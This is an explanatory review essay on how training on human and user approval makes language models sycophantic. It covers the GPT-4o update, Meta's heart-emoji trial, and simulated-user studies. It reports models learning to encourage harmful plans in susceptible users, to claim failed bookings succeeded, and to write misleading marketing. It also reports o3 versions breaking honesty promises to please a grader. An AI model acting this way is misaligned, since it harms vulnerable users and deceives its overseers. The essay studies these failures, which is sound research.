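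A judge with no preference for agreement can still make a model more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 using only the pairs in which GPT-4.1 had picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. OLMo 3 still gave up correct answers more often after this training, though the increase was less than half as large as with the full preference data. They suggest that larger models tend both to write better answers and to give way more often, so a judge that picks for quality will tend to pick answers from the more sycophantic models. However, another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic after training on pairs that GPT had judged. Human raters could pass on sycophancy in the same way. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, so a voter who picks the better answer may also be picking the model that gives way more easily.

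### Agreement without further training

A model can become more agreeable without any new training, because the probabilities of its answers depend on the context. Many chatbots now store facts about their users and put them before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this kind of information affects 14 models, using 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into unwarranted agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the average rate of unwarranted agreement from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

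The researchers used control conditions to rule out some explanations. A profile of the wrong person made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the profile's effect. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered unwarranted agreement by 1.5 points, while a long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points, even when the conversation came from a different fictional user. The profile's effect also shrank when a long conversation separated it from the question.

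The 7 points are not directly comparable with the 3 points from the rubrics, which came from one small model and deliberately chosen values. The fictional users also state their preferences more clearly than most real people do, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller. But when Jain and colleagues gave models real users' conversations and memory profiles in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), agreement often increased.

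However, a profile does not always make a model give in. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* reports that personal information generally led to more emotional validation in the nine models tested. It also led models to challenge users' assumptions more when their role was to give advice, but to abandon their own positions more often when their role was that of a social peer. A company might therefore reduce the harm from stored profiles by changing the model's role, without retraining it.

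None of these experiments shows why models are sensitive to a user's profile. Preference training could have taught them to suit their answers to the person asking. But predicting text would also teach some of this, because what people write usually fits what they have said about themselves. Yang and colleagues tested three models before any fine-tuning, using questions from users who described their background and opinions. The models took the user's side 71 to 72% of the time, while a model that ignored the descriptions would do so half the time.

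### How much of the simple story survives?

Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena leaned modestly towards unwarranted agreement, while those in Community Alignment hardly did. Mathematically, a modest lean is enough to make a model optimised on raters' choices noticeably more sycophantic, so human approval remains a credible cause of sycophancy.

Raters' liking for agreement is much less credible as the main cause in every model. The finished versions of Yang and colleagues' three models sided with the user's opinions 92 to 94% of the time, but they reached that level in different ways. In OLMo 3, preference training added 2 points, and a later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers added 12. Raters did not score the answers in that later stage, so their liking for agreement cannot explain the 12-point increase.

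Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each piece of training text activated it. In the preference data, chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones for all three models, which fits the idea that raters prefer agreement. But the example answers used earlier in training scored about as high on average as the preference data, and the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many of them. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were collections of example answers. The measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone, because high-scoring texts were full of words like "glad" and "fun". It also can't establish that any dataset caused sycophancy.

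The research still lacks an experiment that changes only the raters' choices. Researchers could train one model on a set of human comparisons, and a second on the same set with the choices reversed wherever a rater had picked unwarranted agreement over a correction. The difference in sycophancy between the two models would directly measure the effect of those choices.

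## What happens when a model is trained on the approval of its own users or audience?

Chatbot users give a thumbs-up to answers they receive, and companies can train language models on those ratings. The model then learns from the people its answers are for, much as the woman who posts a garden picture gets likes from the people she posted it for. Hired raters mostly judge answers they will never use. There are good reasons to expect more sycophancy from training on users' ratings than from training on hired raters' ratings.

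### When the person asking is also the judge

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model will become more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Raters may favour an answer that agrees with the user because it sounds supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because it matches their own belief. The second reason would apply more often when users rate answers to their own prompts, since they nearly always believe the mistake they wrote, while an independent rater shares it only some of the time.

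Suppose a fifth of people think that muscle turns into fat. Given one answer that agrees with this and one that doesn't, they choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. Independent raters will then choose it 48% of the time overall, while believers rating answers to their own questions will choose it 80% of the time. If the model agrees 30% of the time before training and β is 1, training on independent ratings lowers that to 28%, and training on the believers' own ratings raises it to 63%. If almost everyone shared the misconception, the two kinds of rating would have much the same effect.

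*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to be wary of users' ratings. When hired raters judge a model's answers, the model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. When users do the rating, their messages reveal something about them, and the model can learn to give different people different answers.

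Shapira and colleagues did not test their conjecture, and nobody else seems to have tested it directly. Results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues fit it, since Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement with plainly invalid moral claims much more than Anthropic's HH-RLHF crowdworkers did. But Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic's crowdworkers also held the conversations they rated, so writing the prompts can't by itself explain the difference. It may matter more whether the person has a real problem at stake.

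*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports two large studies in which people used chatbots for everyday tasks. Participants rated sycophantic versions higher for respect and satisfaction than a version told to put accuracy first, although the sycophantic ones were much less accurate under pressure. So users reward sycophancy, but these studies did not compare their ratings with those of independent raters. To test this difference directly, researchers could ask each participant to write a question about something they believe, rate two answers to it, and then rate two answers to a stranger's question.

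### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

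OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two public explanations, appeared that week and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a more complicated explanation. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

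Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank reply to the short-story writer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs-up signal scores the flattering reply 1.0 higher. If thumbs-ups make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply wins by 0.2, and training makes flattery rarer. If their share rises to 40%, with no change in the users' tastes or the main signal, the flattering reply wins by 0.1, and training makes flattery more common.

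OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to expose a fault in that signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

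The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-ups than many retellings suggest. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the new signal, and OpenAI said only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company's choices also mattered, because users supplied the ratings but OpenAI decided how much they should count. Yang and colleagues complain that explaining sycophancy by user preferences draws attention to users and away from developers, who tend to gain from the extra engagement that sycophantic models bring.

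OpenAI said thumbs ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it did not promise to stop using them. It said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### A live trial with heart emojis

Meta has published a comparison of models trained with different weights on user approval, which OpenAI did not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji from users. They then trained three versions of a large Llama model on rewards for helpfulness and safety. The first had no reward for predicted hearts, the second had a small one (a weight of 0.1, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness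 and 0.3 for safety), and the third had a larger one (0.3).

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The small reward increased the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts grew, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. When the researchers optimized more strongly for hearts, the model began to end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use a heart to close a friendly conversation.

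This is strong evidence that training on users' approval increases approval, because the users were real and the assignment was random. But a bubbly tone isn't necessarily sycophantic. Users also give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase is roughly three more hearts for every 10,000 messages. Hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the chatbot, so a model trained on them learns mostly from those moments and applies what it learns to every kind of conversation. The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals of dangerous requests, since people seldom send a heart when a chatbot turns them down.

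### Training on users who reward bad advice

Before either company published its results, Williams and colleagues had studied the worst behavior a model might learn from users' approval. They thought experimenting on real people would be unethical and too expensive, so they used a second language model to play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these simulated users, who rated its messages. The researchers then trained it toward the conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, and used the new version in the next round.

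The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it gave it. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. The other two covered advice on whether to try something risky, and political questions from users with strong opinions. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that at first almost always behaved well in most of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and claiming to have made bookings that had failed.

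Part of this follows from the design, because the researchers had told the simulated users to reward such answers. A more surprising result came from conversations about harmful plans in which the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible, by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and rewarded good advice. The trained model encouraged the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when the descriptions of the two groups didn't mention gullibility and differed in other ways.

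So few users are enough because the formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately. Suppose harmful encouragement earns 1 point more than good advice from susceptible users, who make up 2% of the population, and 1 point less from everyone else. If the model could not tell the two groups apart, the average gap would be 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96, and training would make encouragement rarer. When the prompt reveals who is susceptible, the gap for those users is +1, and it would be the same if they made up 50% of the population. Their rarity may slow the learning, but it doesn't change the result that strong training approaches.

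The researchers' attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results:

- They mixed ordinary safety training into every round, in some runs as 75% of the data. The harmful advice hardly decreased, but the model did better on standard safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in some settings the chatbot still learned to give harmful answers from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking task, it stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather.

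Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, probably because the test questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful advice. OpenAI's tests missed a change that affected users in general, and a change that affects only a few would be even harder to detect.

When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its answer, so these justifications don't settle whether it was seeking approval.

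These results date from 2024 and come from small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A later experiment, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), kept the division between susceptible and other users but used a different training method. Safety training reduced the eventual harm in some conversation designs and increased it in others, so one remedy may not work everywhere.

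The results matter outside the laboratory only if some real users reward advice that harms them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Many users found the flattery irritating, and one with health anxiety said the chatbot kept supplying illness statistics that made the anxiety worse. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming answers. The study can't show how common such users are, because it searched for posts about sycophancy, and wanting comfort is different from rewarding harm. Still, its findings make it plausible that a few per cent of users are susceptible.

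### Competing for an audience

Unlike a chatbot's answer, which has to please one person, an advertisement or campaign message has to please many people and compete with other messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win this kind of competition. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages, commented on them and chose one.

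In one method, the researchers trained the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience chose. The second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to check whether the messages were misleading. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original, with 50% meaning no improvement, and what share of its messages were misleading.

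| Setting and model | Misleading before training | Wins, trained on choices | Misleading, trained on choices | Wins, comments added | Misleading, comments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 50.1% | 1.4% | 50.5% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 55.9% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 52.4% | 7.0% | 53.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 54.2% | 6.4% | 54.9% | 6.4% |
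| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 55.4% | 4.0% | 57.5% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 52.8% | 6.6% | 52.4% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in ten of the twelve comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Populist language, such as warnings about a "radical progressive left", also increased in all four election runs, by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Likes can similarly teach Twitter users to express outrage, though the audience in these experiments was a language model.

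The evidence for a trade-off between winning and honesty is less consistent than El and Zou's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misleading pitches rose by about 6%, from 2.3% to 2.4%. Qwen's pitches became more misleading without winning any more sales, and Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming more accurate. Some changes are also too small to trust. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance, though the rise in its misleading social media posts, from about 17 to 49, was almost certainly not chance.

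El and Zou also asked people to compare the trained Llama model's pitches with the original model's. People chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the same rate as the simulated audience. So the simulation predicted people's overall preference, at least for one model in one setting. El and Zou did not repeat this check for elections or social media.

A simulated audience that makes only one choice can't show what happens afterward. A customer who buys a phone case because the pitch falsely promised silicone will discover what it is made of, and may return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller. Voters hear rival candidates dispute false claims. These reactions could penalize the deception that the first choice rewarded, or they could come too late and too rarely to matter.

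Training can also exploit the quirks of a simulated audience. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained software agents with simulated customers. An agent trained with a very predictable customer earned more reward in training but did worse on a separate test than one trained with a more varied customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users are more polite than real ones. Telling the simulator to say "please" and "thank you" less often moved 11 of 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty. One model playing 20 people with different biographies may therefore provide far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

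### Asking people later

People may approve of an answer before they know how it turns out, so one remedy is to ask them afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. A chatbot rewarded as soon as the conversation ends can earn a high reward by claiming that every television has 8K.

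The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation. For another, they simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the requirement before collecting the rating. A language model supplied the ratings in both cases. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' purchases fell. With the later ratings, both rose.

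They then tried both chatbots on 200 people, half with each:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The real value was −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying £1,000 when £800 would have been enough scored 0.8. The first row of the table shows that a company looking only at immediate ratings could not have told a chatbot that left most people with regrets from one that usually helped them, so it would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

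The benefit for sycophancy was much smaller. On a standard benchmark, where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before this training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on later ones. The model learned not to invent product features in the shopping task, but this seems to have done little to reduce its tendency to agree with users.

Delayed ratings work here because the chatbot can change what customers expect but not whether the television has 8K. Personal advice is harder to judge this way. If a chatbot persuades someone that their sister was entirely to blame for an argument, they may still be satisfied with the advice a year later because they still believe it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), whose position paper calls for an optional chatbot mode that aims at long-term well-being, also note that outcomes such as regret or progress towards a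 goal arrive late, have many causes and are hard to observe. This makes it difficult to tell which of a chatbot's answers contributed to them, so companies may use whatever is easy to measure instead.

Whether people come back is easy to count, and Meta's team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. But people may return because the advice was good or because they have come to depend on the chatbot. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could therefore reduce sycophancy or entrench it, depending on how the company measures satisfaction.

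### Does a model go easier on its own user?

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (August 2026) describes a way to test this using Reddit posts about the posters' own opinions or actions. Each model first judges a post as if an unspecified person had written it. The researchers ask for this judgment in five neutral ways and take the majority verdict as the model's independent view. The model then replies to the same post as a message from its user. If the reply leaves out a criticism from the independent view, the model has been more lenient with its user. The paper reports that emotional context makes models more sycophantic.

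Leaving out a criticism is milder than endorsing a mistake, and it is sometimes kind. The same test can't show where the habit comes from. Training on users' thumbs-ups would teach a model to be gentler with the person it is addressing than with a stranger, but so would imitating people, who also tend to be franker about someone who is absent.

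## Is the learning process the same in people and in models?

The best argument that people and models learn from approval in the same way is mathematical. The same equation describes how answers spread as engineers raise the optimisation pressure on a model and how a simple learner changes, on average, as it collects rewards.

### One equation for both learners

Shapira and colleagues use a formula for the best policy that RLHF could reach at a given optimisation pressure, β. In logarithms, it is

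log π(y) = log π_base(y) + β × r(y) − log Z

Differentiating with respect to β shows how the probability of an answer responds when engineers raise the pressure slightly. The base policy does not depend on β, so its term disappears. The term β × r(y) leaves r(y), and log Z leaves the mean reward under the policy at that β. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so

dπ(y)/dβ = π(y) × (r(y) − mean reward)

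This is the replicator equation from biology, in which types with above-average reproductive success take a growing share of a population. Here the types are answers and their shares are probabilities. In the muscle example, the base policy agrees with the user 30% of the time, and its mean reward is 0.65. Agreement has a reward of 1.0, so its probability grows at a rate of 0.3 × (1.0 − 0.65) = 0.105, or about one percentage point when β rises by 0.1.

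A psychological theory of learning that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller proposed in the 1950s leads to the same equation. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) applied a version of the theory, known as Cross learning, to games. In Cross learning, every reward u lies between 0 and 1. After an action earns u, its probability p rises by α × u × (1 − p), where α is a learning rate. The probability q of each other action falls by α × u × q.

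Suppose the woman with the garden pictures starts with half garden and half cooking. Garden pictures get 30 likes and cooking gets 20, which count as rewards of 0.3 and 0.2. With α at 0.1, a garden post raises the probability of another garden picture from 50% to 51.5%, and a cooking post lowers it to 49%. She posts each half the time, so the average change is a rise of 0.25 percentage points. The same averaging works for any number of actions and gives

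average change in p = α × p × (u − mean reward)

This again leads to the replicator equation, although the woman never compares her likes with what she expected. Even cooking becomes more likely each time she posts it, and garden pictures take over only because they gain more. Börgers and Sarin proved that as the steps become very small, the learner's path over any fixed period approaches the one the equation predicts.

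Neither paper compares likes with preference training. That comparison is a synthesis of their results, and so is the main conclusion that people and models both come to show a trait more often when it tends to accompany approval. If the woman's followers care only about colour, and her garden pictures are more colourful than her cooking pictures, she will post more of her garden. Similarly, rewarding a friendly tone can make a model more agreeable.

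### How close is the match?

β is a setting and not a measure of time. The derivative compares finished models trained at different pressures, so it does not say how one model changes during training. But the replicator equation does describe training if engineers use natural gradient ascent, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows. This method measures each step by how far it moves the model's probabilities, not its parameters. Training for longer without a penalty then has the same effect as choosing a larger β, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty acted much like stopping early.

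Ordinary gradient ascent follows a different equation, which Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) derive in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, and the better-rewarded kind has probability p. Its log-odds grow at a constant rate under the replicator equation, but ordinary gradient ascent multiplies that rate by 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 1%. Rare answers therefore spread much more slowly than the replicator equation predicts, although the best-rewarded ones still tend to take over.

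The same factor applies to a person who learns from prediction errors. In the first garden example, each error changed the log-odds of the kind of picture the woman had just posted by 0.04 times the error. Once her expectation matches her average likes, the log-odds of a garden picture change on average by 0.04 × 2p(1 − p) × the difference in likes between the two subjects. With two options, a simple rule for people and a simple rule for models therefore depart from the replicator equation in the same way.

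More realistic learning rules also come close to the replicator equation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that GRPO, a current training method that scores several answers to a prompt against each other, produces replicator-type changes when the grading contains no errors. Ianni analysed a model of human learning, based on experiments with people playing games, in which learning slows with practice. The model also follows replicator-type equations, up to an error term.

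Even in theory, the match is limited. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin note that the learning model reduces to the replicator equation only under certain conditions. Otherwise the model also includes an effect called probability matching, which usually means choosing each option about as often as it is rewarded instead of settling on the best one. Large steps also let luck decide the outcome. With α at 1, a single post that received the maximum reward would raise the probability of choosing its subject again to 100%. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a Cross learner stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1, so the woman would post only about that subject from then on.

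A bigger problem for the argument is that so many processes fit the replicator equation. It was developed for populations of animals, where a type can spread without any individual learning anything. If two learners both fit the equation, better-rewarded behaviour gains at the expense of the rest in both, but they could still differ in what counts as a reward, what they remember and what they are trying to do.

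### What the equation leaves out

Models fitted to people's posting mostly describe when people post, whereas the replicator equation describes what they choose. In Lindström and colleagues' account, a person weighs the effort of posting against the likes forgone by waiting. A chatbot makes no such decision, because it answers when a user writes to it. The KL penalty applies to differences from the base policy rather than to the act of answering.

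The average reward affects how fast a person acts, but in a model's training it serves only as a standard of comparison. Suppose every post the woman makes starts to get five more likes. The gap between garden and cooking is still 10, so on average the replicator equation predicts no change in her choice of subject. But if she posts both equally often, her average rises from 25 likes to 30, and by the formula for the best pace she should wait about 17% less time between posts. In RLHF, adding five points to every answer's score changes nothing, because the average rises by five too.

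People also respond less and less to additional likes. Lindström and colleagues found that posting rates rose with the rate of likes and then levelled off, as lever-pressing does in laboratory animals. A curve that levels off fitted better than a straight line in all four of their datasets. Part of the relationship is automatic, since anyone who posts more collects more likes per day, but the levelling is consistent with their other evidence that likes matter less to people who have many. In the RLHF formula, by contrast, an extra point of reward has the same proportional effect however high the score already is. With β at 1, each point multiplies an answer's weight by 2.72.

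The table compares a person, as the fitted models describe them, with a language model in standard preference training.

| | Person posting for likes | Model in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Likes, to the extent that the person values them | A score that the developer chooses, usually from a reward model |
| Timing of updates | After each post | In batches, during training |
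| Anchor | The person's own recent behaviour | The base policy |
| Exploration | Trying new subjects and watching what others post | Sampling answers at random |
| Satiation | Each extra like tends to count for less | None, unless the developer adds it |
| Habit | A separate influence alongside reward | No separate process in training, but fixed behaviour afterwards |
| Learning in use | Continues | Stops, unless the company trains the model again |

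Habit and the base policy both limit how much behaviour changes. Turner and colleagues model habit as a running average of a person's past waits, so it shifts as the person changes, while the base policy stays fixed throughout a training run. In the muscle example, training with β at 1 raises agreement from 30% to 41%, and the best compromise remains 41% however long the run lasts. If the company then used the trained model as the base policy for another run with the same rewards, agreement would rise to 54%. After four runs in this sequence, it would reach 76%, the same as after a single run with β at 4. A series of cautious-looking runs can therefore change a model as much as one run at high pressure, if each starts from the model the last one produced.

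*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the equation for a learner that keeps trying every option with some randomness. It is the replicator equation plus a term that pushes the learner towards choosing all options equally often. The KL penalty has the same mathematical form but pushes towards the base policy. If the woman's two subjects had the same reward gap as the muscle answers, 0.5, and she explored with an equivalent amount of randomness, she would settle at 62% garden pictures wherever she started. The model settles at 41% because the penalty pulls it towards its starting point of 30%.

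Without an anchor, both people and models can lose variety by accident. If roses and tulips earn the same likes, a person may still happen to post roses more often early on, and under Cross learning each of those posts makes another rose more likely. Ahmadi and colleagues describe something similar in models that write by gradually filling in masked text. When two routes to an answer earn the same reward, the model reinforces the one it happens to sample more often, and then samples it even more. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in its theoretical model that, without a KL penalty, training narrows to whichever successful strategies were most likely at the start.

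People can pick up new behavior by copying others, which the basic learning equations leave out. Someone who has never posted about birds may see a friend's picture of a heron and post one of their own. A language model gives almost every possible answer some small probability, but a useful answer may be so rare that training never samples it.

The comparison changes after training, when a deployed model's parameters are fixed. If a habit is behaviour that continues regardless of the reward it now brings, the model then looks entirely habitual. A thumbs-down does not make it less likely to flatter the next user unless the company later trains on that rating. The model can still respond to a user's objections or to stored information about the user, but those responses may or may not be aimed at approval.

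### Who has a stake in approval?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that reward works on people and models for different reasons. A dog learning to sit for a treat wants the treat before training begins, so the trainer uses a stake that already exists. In RLHF, the developer creates the stake by designing the reward. A person's wish for approval comes from evolution and upbringing, and family and friends keep renewing it. A language model has no body to feed and no stake in its own survival.

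On this account, the trained model has an "emulated stake", meaning that it acts as though pleasing the user mattered to it, but without the wish to fit in or the fear of losing someone's affection that would usually explain such behaviour in a person. Once in use, the model no longer receives the reward.

This argument is right about the difference in control. Developers can reverse a reward by swapping the labels on the training data. When Blank and colleagues did this with some of OLMo 3's comparisons, the model almost stopped giving way to users. A trainer can't make a dog dislike food so easily. The difference is smaller for likes, because nobody is born wanting them. The companies that put a count under every picture helped create that desire, even if they built it on an older desire for approval.

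Anagnou and Salge also give the main reply to their own argument. They count something as a stake if an agent changes its behaviour when that thing is affected, wherever the stake came from. By this standard, a model and a person could respond to approval in the same way for different reasons, and someone who only wants to predict their behaviour could ignore those reasons.

Bito and colleagues (2026) tested whether models conform for social reasons by changing what was at stake socially. Each model took part in a simulated meeting and voted on a question with no correct answer, after hearing colleagues argue for the other side. Models went along with the group more when the ballot was named instead of secret, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models conformed for social reasons like these.

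That looks like concern for approval, but preference training may not be its source. In another experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), simulated participants all gave the same wrong answer before the model answered. Training models to follow instructions made them conform less, and much less in two of the four model families. The tendency to conform seems to have come from predicting text written by people who did care what others thought. Anagnou and Salge state that the only stake a model has during RLHF is the one the developer gives it, but the model may bring others from its earlier training.

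The origin of a stake could still matter in new situations. Anagnou and Salge expect emulated stakes to misfire more often, making a model conform where it has nothing to gain. They also warn that a model may respond to criticism by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. A study of whether models care about approval therefore has to measure how they behave after criticism as well as what they say.

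### Does reward become the goal?

A learner can have a stake in approval without aiming at it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a learner's behaviour without automatically becoming the learner's goal. His example is eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the first bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". Few of those thoughts are about reward, so you mostly become someone who seeks out pizza and friends.

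The model's praise for the short-story writer might likewise come from something like a rule to find a good point in every story, to reassure anxious people, or to say what raters like. All three could produce the same answer and earn the same reward. Only the last is approval-seeking, and the reward alone doesn't make the model more likely to learn it than the other two.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it. This is a reply to the objection that training should favour learners that aim at reward, since they should get the most of it. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours robots that look for red objects just as much as robots that look for reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but few people aim to do that.

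This reply refutes the claim that learners must end up aiming at reward, but it does not show that they won't. Turner accepts that some people care about reward itself. The essay suggests that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. It also says that Turner had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. This gap is important because a language model has already been trained on text about graders, ratings and people who say what others want to hear. Training can strengthen a rule about pleasing raters only if the model already has something like that rule, and a language model could have learned one from such text.

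People and models also get different information about their rewards. The woman can see that a picture got 30 likes and think about why, so she could plan her next picture to win likes after a single successful post. In standard RLHF, the score goes to the training program and never appears in the text the model reads, so the model would have to infer what the scoring favours from its training and from what it has read.

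### Making approval worthless

Animal psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to tell whether an action is goal-directed or habitual. They train a rat to press a lever for a particular food. Then, away from the lever, they make that food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with nausea. When they give the rat the lever again, no food comes out, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. If it presses less than before, it was pressing to get the food, and if it presses as much as before, the pressing has become a habit.

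To run this test on the woman, researchers would have to make likes worthless to her. They could tell her that automated accounts will hand out next month's likes at random, and hide the counts so that she can't learn from them. If she goes back to posting her cooking, she was posting her garden for the approval. If she keeps posting her garden, she may have a habit, or she may have come to enjoy garden pictures for their own sake. Asking which pictures she would rather have on her own wall could help separate the two. A preference for the cooking pictures would point to habit, which Turner and colleagues describe as persisting even when it conflicts with a person's explicit goals.

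Devaluing approval is harder with a model, because a model can't be sated with it. Researchers can instead change what the model believes about its graders, the people or programs that judge it. But if they do this by stating a grader's preferences in the prompt, it is hard to tell whether the model is seeking approval or following instructions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in July 2026, describes a way to reduce this problem. The researchers further trained models on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treated some claim about the grader as true.

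In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty but that the grader used in training rewarded finishing the task no matter what. A second copy of the model learned the opposite about the grader. The researchers gave both copies the same task and measured how closely each one's behaviour followed what it had learned about the grader. Apollo Research explains that the conflict is necessary because a model aiming for a high score and one aiming to do the job properly behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work.

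The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities. On several tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The late versions broke promises to be honest when they believed the grader prioritized finishing the task. Models the researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in grading became much more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader. A model could also act on such a belief without mentioning it.

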